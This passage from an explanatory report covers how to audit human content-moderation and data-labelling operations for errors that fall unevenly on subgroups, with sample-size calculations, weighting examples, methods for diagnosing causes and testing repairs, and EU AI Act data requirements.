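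Similar comparisons have found bias in some settings but not in others. Dong and colleagues cite research on fundraising in which African American founders were less likely than white founders to receive money for projects with identical characteristics. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an experiment in which people chose between equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Without AI, they showed no preference for white or non-white applicants. When an AI system favoured either group, they tended to follow it, and when it was severely biased, they chose its preferred candidates about 90 per cent of the time. A company that shows its raters a model's suggestions should therefore include those suggestions in the test, or it may wrongly conclude that its process is fair.

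Törnberg's tests of AI models showed that varying only names can miss a bias against a dialect. Dialect is harder to vary than a name because rewriting a post may change its meaning or make it sound unnatural, so fluent speakers need to check that the two versions match.

A difference in labels can also be correct. For example, Meta's policy allows people to use a slur about themselves, so the correct label for the same sentence can depend on who wrote it. Even when the labels should match, the test does not show whether raters are too strict with one group or too lenient with the other.

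Matched items cannot detect errors that do not depend on the cue. If raters do not understand a reclaimed slur, they may remove the post whatever name appears on it. The test would then find no difference, even if nearly all the people whose posts are removed belong to one group.

### Which errors each method can detect

Chew and colleagues' measurement framework distinguishes errors due to the item, the rater and the occasion. Its second version adds a term, $\delta_{ij}$, for how a particular rater reads a particular item. They use this term for differences of interpretation that may be legitimate, but under a policy with one right answer it can also represent a rater's prejudice against a group. The table shows which of these errors each method can detect when they affect one subgroup more than another.

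| Source of error | Imitating the rater, with some expert labels | Decoupled confident learning | Many-facet Rasch model | Matched items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most raters misread the same posts | Yes | No | No | Only if an identity cue causes it |
| One rater is harsher on one group | Yes | Sometimes, if other raters' labels outweigh it | Yes, compared with other raters | Yes, with enough items for that rater |
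| Raters make random slips | Often not | Yes | Not directly | No |

Only the method with expert labels can reliably detect errors that raters share, which majority voting and the Dawid–Skene model do not correct. A company with a small budget for experts should therefore probably spend it on posts that its raters may all misread, such as those in an unfamiliar dialect, and use the cheaper methods for the rest.

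Without experts, the results also depend heavily on what counts as an error. Chew and colleagues analysed Weber-Genzel and colleagues' labels using two definitions. When they counted any departure from the raters' consensus as an error, the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for others. When they counted a label as an error only if the rater later rejected their own explanation for it, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous items. Under the first definition, errors varied more between items than between raters, while under the second, nearly all the variation was between raters. A manager using the first definition might therefore rewrite the hard items, while one using the second might retrain particular raters. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from only four raters.

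## Auditing and correcting a large labelling operation

Auditors of a labelling operation first decide which groups and harms to examine. They then draw a sample of items, have experts relabel it, and compare the experts' labels with the raters'. If the raters make more mistakes on one subgroup, someone has to find the cause, try to correct it and measure again.

Many labelling projects do not report even simpler checks. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, about 300 of which used human raters. They rated quality management excellent in a quarter of those 300, good in about 45 per cent and subpar in about 30 per cent.

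| Practice | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Measuring agreement between raters | 52% |
| Checking labels in a separate step | 41% |
| Running a pilot | 22% |
| Training raters | 18% |
| Estimating the share of wrong labels | 18% |
| Testing raters with gold items | 9% |
| Giving raters feedback | 8% |

One author assigned all the grades, and some projects may have done more than they reported. However, the papers came from leading conferences, so Klie and colleagues think their figures are probably too favourable. They did not record whether any project compared error rates between subgroups.

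### Choosing groups and harms

A post's author and its target, if it has one, may belong to different groups. Removing a harmless post mainly hurts its author, so auditors should compare false positive rates by the author's group. Missing an abusive post mainly hurts its target, so they should compare false negative rates by the targeted group. A company that compares error rates only by the author's group could fail to notice that its raters overlook abuse of a religious minority.

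An audit that uses broad groups can miss a high error rate in a smaller group. Suppose raters wrongly flag 12 per cent of harmless posts in Palestinian Arabic and 4 per cent in other Arabic dialects, and a quarter of all harmless Arabic posts are in Palestinian Arabic. An audit of all Arabic posts together would find an error rate of 6 per cent, which might not look alarming.

Auditors should also record what action the rater took on each post. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from a professional association for moderation staff, lists choosing the wrong action as a separate kind of error. If raters correctly identify violations by two groups but suspend accounts more readily in one group, an audit of yes-or-no labels will not detect the difference.

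### How many items experts need to label

Suppose raters wrongly flag 5 per cent of one subgroup's harmless posts and 8 per cent of another's. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference with a standard test at the 5 per cent level, the number of truly negative posts with expert labels in each subgroup should be about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84\times 0.1211}{0.0009} \approx 1{,}055$$

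where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two false positive rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. Small gaps take far more labels to detect than large ones.

| False positive rates | Truly negative posts needed in each subgroup |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 5% and 8% | about 1,055 |
| 5% and 6% | about 8,150 |

With 200 posts per subgroup, an audit would detect a gap between error rates of 5 and 8 per cent only about 23 per cent of the time. Klie and colleagues found in their survey that 200 was the median sample size among projects that estimated their error rate from part of the data, and that none of these projects gave a statistical reason for its choice. They recommend at least 500 items, which is enough to measure a 5 per cent error rate to within about two percentage points, though comparing two groups requires more.

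Comparing false positive rates between subgroups requires posts that are truly harmless, and nobody knows in advance which ones are. If 10 per cent of posts break the rule, experts will have to label about 1,170 randomly chosen posts per subgroup to find 1,055 harmless ones. Comparing false negative rates takes more labelling. Distinguishing a false negative rate of 20 per cent from one of 30 per cent requires only about 290 posts per subgroup that truly break the rule, but finding them means labelling 2,900 random posts if 10 per cent of posts break the rule and 29,000 if 1 per cent do.

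These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes that errors are independent. If each rater made 20 of the sampled decisions, and errors by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the audit needs $1 + 19 \times 0.05 = 1.95$ times as many posts. Spreading the sample over more raters reduces the problem. Checking many subgroups also produces false alarms. Ten independent comparisons, each tested at the 5 per cent level, have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm even if raters treat every group alike. Testing each comparison at the 0.5 per cent level largely prevents this, but raises the required sample from 1,055 posts to about 1,790.

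### Oversampling and weighting

Most posts are easy to label, so experts who audit a random sample spend much of their time on posts such as birthday greetings. Auditors can instead sample more of the posts that raters flagged or disagreed about, or that were hard for a model to classify. They should still include some posts on which all the raters agreed, because errors that raters share will be among them.

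A sample like this no longer resembles the full set of posts, so auditors weight each sampled post by the number of posts it represents. If a category contains $N$ posts and experts label $n$ of them, each labelled post has weight $N/n$. In a hypothetical example, raters have judged 10,000 posts from one subgroup, and experts relabel 500 of the posts that raters flagged and 500 of those they left up.

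| | Flagged by raters | Left up by raters |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Posts that experts relabel | 500 | 500 |
| – harmless, according to experts | 200 | 475 |
| – violating, according to experts | 300 | 25 |
| Weight of each sampled post | 2 | 18 |

Without weights, the false positive rate seems to be $200/675$, or 30 per cent, and the false negative rate $25/325$, or 8 per cent. With weights, the rates are $400/8{,}950$, or 4 per cent, and $450/1{,}050$, or 43 per cent. An auditor who forgot the weights would conclude that raters were far too strict with this group, when their main failing is that they miss violations. The weighted false negative rate is uncertain because it depends on only 25 missed violations, and chance alone could put it between about 32 and 51 per cent.

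Oversampling a small subgroup works the same way. Suppose a subgroup produces 2 per cent of posts but makes up half of the audit sample, and raters mislabel 12 per cent of its posts and 4 per cent of everyone else's. The auditor can compare those two rates directly, but has to weight them by each group's share of all posts to get the overall error rate of 4.2 per cent. Without weights, the sample would give 8 per cent.

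### Getting expert labels

Experts should not see the raters' answers, because they may defer to them. If raters wrongly flag 5 per cent of one group's harmless posts and 8 per cent of another's, and experts let 30 per cent of those mistakes stand, the measured rates will be about 3.6 and 5.7 per cent, and the gap will appear to be about two percentage points instead of three. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) audited software that had labelled 19,405 research papers by having a person relabel a sample of 1,000 without seeing the software's labels or its reasons. The results were then weighted to represent the full collection.

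A large sample does not make up for poor expert labels. The creators of TACRED, a dataset for training models to recognise relationships such as who works for whom, inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7 per cent of the labels were wrong. Another team later checked every item and found that 23.9 per cent were wrong. Sampling error is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, although Klie and colleagues use this case to argue for larger samples. With 300 randomly chosen items, an estimate of 6.7 per cent is compatible with true rates of roughly 4 to 10 per cent. The sample may not have been random, or the two teams may have applied different standards. If the creators were too lenient, inspecting 3,000 items would have made their estimate more precise but still too low.

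The quality of expert labels matters more as software takes over the original decisions. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, write in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that within a defined area of moderation, automated systems now decide essentially every eligible item unless the law requires human review or oversight. People there have moved from deciding cases to measuring quality. Agarwal and colleagues warn that these reviewers share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they measure, so an audit may miss mistakes that the reviewers and the system have in common.

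At least two experts should label part of the sample independently. For posts in a dialect, these experts should be fluent in it. Their disagreements will help identify why raters make errors.

### Gold items, second review and appeals

Between audits, companies can run cheaper checks by slipping *gold items*, which have known expert labels, into a rater's queue as a test. Companies can use them to quickly identify raters who are careless or have misunderstood the task, but they are less useful for finding out whether one rater is unfair to one group. If a rater flags 8 of 100 harmless gold items from a subgroup, the rater's true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent. Pooling the results from a whole site gives a better estimate.

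If the gold items are all clear-cut, raters can score well on them and still misjudge borderline posts. If the expert label for a reclaimed slur is wrong, raters who know the dialect will fail the test, and the company may train them to make the expert's mistake.

In *blind second review*, another rater labels the item without seeing the first answer, and an expert decides if the two differ. Like majority voting, this catches most random slips but misses many errors that raters share. If each rater has a 70 per cent chance of mistaking a reclaimed slur for an attack, both will be wrong on 49 per cent of such posts, and the expert will never see those posts.

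Reviewing decisions before they become final does not necessarily improve them. Agarwal and colleagues cite research on the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5 to 10 per cent of its draft decisions for a quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back.

Appeals are another source of evidence, although the people who appeal are not typical of everyone whose posts a company removes. Agarwal and colleagues propose using successful appeals to establish a minimum number of mistaken removals. Suppose a company promises that no more than 3 per cent of its removals will be mistaken, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. If every reversal is an admission of error, at least 4.7 per cent of the removals were mistaken. The company could still have met its target only if more than 36 per cent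 of the reversals were made for other reasons, such as new evidence from users.

A company could do this calculation separately for each language or dialect. It might find that it missed its target for one group, but it could not use the results to rank the groups, because a group whose members seldom appeal will have few reversals however badly raters treat it. For the same reason, a low count would not show that the company met its target. Agarwal and colleagues' work is theoretical and includes no results from Meta.

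### When group membership is missing or wrong

Auditors often do not know which group an item belongs to. Bakalar and colleagues note that internet platforms may ask users for their age and gender but rarely collect or infer their race, religion or sexual orientation. Facebook lacked the data to analyse fairness for some groups.

Auditors can guess membership from names, language or photographs, but wrong guesses usually make a real gap look smaller. If a share $m$ of the items assigned to each of two groups really belongs to the other, then

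$$\text{measured gap} = (1-2m)\times\text{true gap}$$

If 20 per cent of the posts recorded in each group actually belong to the other group ($m$ = 20 per cent), false positive rates of 5 and 8 per cent are measured as 5.6 and 7.4 per cent. An audit then needs about 2,940 harmless posts in each group to detect the smaller gap, instead of 1,055.

The formula assumes that mistakes about group membership are unrelated to the raters' mistakes. If software recognises a dialect mainly by slurs its speakers have reclaimed, it will assign to the group the posts that raters are most likely to misread, and the gap will look wider than it is. Bakalar and colleagues regard the effect of such connections as an open question.

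Group labels can be unreliable when they come from images, as research on skin tone shows. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,329 patches of skin on 64 patients at a cancer centre. Online raters used close-up images to classify each patient on the Fitzpatrick scale, the six-level scale that most dermatology datasets use. They matched the dermatologists' classification 55.8 per cent of the time. They did best at the ends of the scale (74.2 per cent for type I and 79.6 per cent for type VI) and worst in the middle (36.1 per cent for type IV).

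This is only partly the raters' fault. The scale describes how skin reacts to the sun, and the dermatologists had based their classification on a questionnaire about burning and tanning, so raters cannot fully determine a person's skin type from a photograph. The Monk scale, a chart of ten shades, measures visible tone more directly. When two raters used it on patients in person, their agreement was 0.75 on weighted Cohen's kappa. But under white light, the shades raters chose from photographs averaged 0.70 steps lighter than those chosen in person, enough to move some people into a different group.

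Software did not solve the problem, because the colour values that the researchers extracted from close-up images hardly agreed with readings from a colorimeter, a device that measures colour directly on the skin. The colorimeter gave almost identical results when they repeated a measurement.

The number of skin tone categories also matters. In Shah, Sankhe and colleagues' *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025), models that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant scored an AUC of 0.87 on Fitzpatrick types I and II when trained only on those types. When the training data also included types III and IV, the AUC fell to 0.84. Each model trained on only 165 images, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Critics say the Fitzpatrick scale divides dark skin more coarsely than light, which could also make an audit less likely to detect differences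 among dark-skinned patients.

Labels for group membership therefore need their own checks. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) had raters record the age, sex and skin tone of more than 90,000 people in street scenes. To measure agreement, they planned for at least five raters to label a minimum of 6 per cent of the items. They also excluded people who appeared very small in the images, because earlier work suggested raters disagree more about them.

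### Finding the cause

The pattern of errors is a first clue to their cause. If experts who understand both the dialect and the policy disagree about a post, the policy probably does not settle the case. If the experts agree but raters at every site make the same mistake, the instructions may be misleading, or the screen may leave something out. If the mistakes come mostly from a few raters or one site, the likely cause is training or staffing. Bakalar and colleagues similarly distinguish problems with particular raters from systematic ones, which they would trace to the guidelines or to how the company selects raters.

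*Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (Yang, Smart and Theron, 2023), a short paper from Google, suggests statistical tests for such audits. In its example, three reviewers answered nine questions about each of 1,528 products to check whether companies were marketing them to suitable audiences. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.65 on one question and 0.09 on another, which suggested that the second question was badly designed. To find out whether a particular team is the problem, the paper recommends measuring each team's error rate against known correct answers, then comparing the rates with a t-test for two teams or an analysis of variance for more.

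*Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* uses synthetic data in its example and does not compare subgroups. Its abstract on Google's research site states that the methods can reduce reviewer bias, but the paper does not test any remedy. Low agreement on one question does not prove that the question is badly worded, because kappa also falls when one answer is rare.

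The three patterns can mislead in other ways, and a company can run small experiments to check them:

- *Every site makes the same mistake.* Perhaps none of the raters knows the dialect. The company can give better instructions to a random half of them. If their errors do not fall, it probably needs different raters.
- *One site does worse than the others.* It may simply receive harder posts. The company can send the same few hundred posts to every site and compare the results.
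- *The experts agree.* They may share a blind spot, so fluent speakers from outside the company should check some of their labels.

### Repairs, and the evidence for them

| What the audit finds | Likely cause | Repair | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree | Policy | Clarify or change the rule | Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement in an experiment with 60 raters, which did not check accuracy |
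| Raters everywhere make the same mistake | Instructions or missing context | Rewrite the instructions, add pictures, show more context | Pictures cut severe errors by 14 to 52 per cent in surgical images, but longer text alone did not help |
| A few raters or one site make most mistakes | Training or staffing | Train raters, or send the posts to others | Raters with more training agree more |

The evidence in the first two rows comes from Röttger and colleagues and from Rädsch and colleagues. Neither the table nor the experiment in which raters learned a tweet's probable dialect shows that a repair narrowed an accuracy gap between subgroups.

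Klie and colleagues cite a 2011 analysis of earlier studies, which found that raters with more intensive training agreed with each other more. But training can also teach all raters the same mistake. Meta's system for sending Arabic posts to raters who know the dialect is a promising way to fix a staffing problem, but outsiders still cannot tell how well it works.

About a quarter of the projects in Klie and colleagues' survey hired only crowdworkers who had completed enough earlier tasks or had a high enough approval rate, but a 2021 analysis they cite found no clear relation between such requirements and the quality of the work. A paid test on sample items is probably a better way to choose raters, especially if it includes the dialect they will read.

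Bakalar and colleagues suggest nudging raters who are too strict or too lenient towards a better threshold, because psychologists have found that people change their thresholds when given an incentive. However, the experiment they cite was about recognition memory. A general bonus for flagging less would also make raters more lenient with groups they already judge correctly. Any bonus should therefore depend on accuracy with the affected group's posts.

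Fixing the labelling process does not correct existing labels. In the weighted example above, relabelling all 1,000 flagged posts would correct about 400 errors, or one for every 2.5 posts that experts check. Relabelling the 9,000 posts that raters left up would correct about 450, or one for every 20. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the company should start with the flagged posts. If it has changed the policy, it also has to find old labels that were correct under the previous rule but are wrong under the new one.

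### Measuring again

After a change to the labelling process, experts should label a new sample of posts without knowing which ones raters labelled before the change and which after. The sample should be new because testing raters on posts from their training sessions would show only that they remembered the answers.

A fall in errors does not prove that the repair worked. Suppose 20 sites all have a true false positive rate of 6 per cent, and auditors check 200 harmless posts from each. The worst site's measured rate will typically be about 9 per cent by chance. If the company retrains that site and measures again, the measured rate will probably fall to about 6 per cent even if the retraining was useless.

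The best solution is to choose at random which raters get the new training or instructions. If that is impossible, Yang and colleagues recommend *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in a group that received the repair with the change in one that did not:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{repaired}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{unrepaired}}$$

If false positives for a subgroup fall from 12 to 7 per cent at a retrained site, and from 11 to 9 per cent at a site that was not retrained, the estimated effect of the training is the difference between the two falls, a reduction of three percentage points. The method assumes that both sites would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This is doubtful if the company retrained the first site because that site had just had an unusually bad month.

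The comparison also needs more expert labels. To detect a fall from 8 to 5 per cent at one site while another stays at 8, experts would have to label about 2,340 harmless posts from each site both before and after the repair, or more than 9,000 in all. A company that can afford only a small audit may find a large disparity but be unable to prove that it has fixed it.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will make parts of this process compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, their developers must properly manage and label their training, validation and test data. They must examine the data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative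 and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Article 10 does not specify an acceptable error rate, a sample size or which subgroups to compare.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Ordinary content moderation is not on the list of high-risk uses.

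The amended Act also addresses the lack of group data. Its new *Article 4a*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows developers to use sensitive information, such as ethnicity or religion, to detect and correct bias when no other data would be adequate. It extends this permission to AI systems that are not high-risk, without obliging anyone to look for bias in them. Companies must keep the data secure, document why they needed it and not let other parties access it, so a company that outsources its labelling may have to compare the groups itself. They must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends. Auditors should therefore measure the effect of a repair before they delete the group data.
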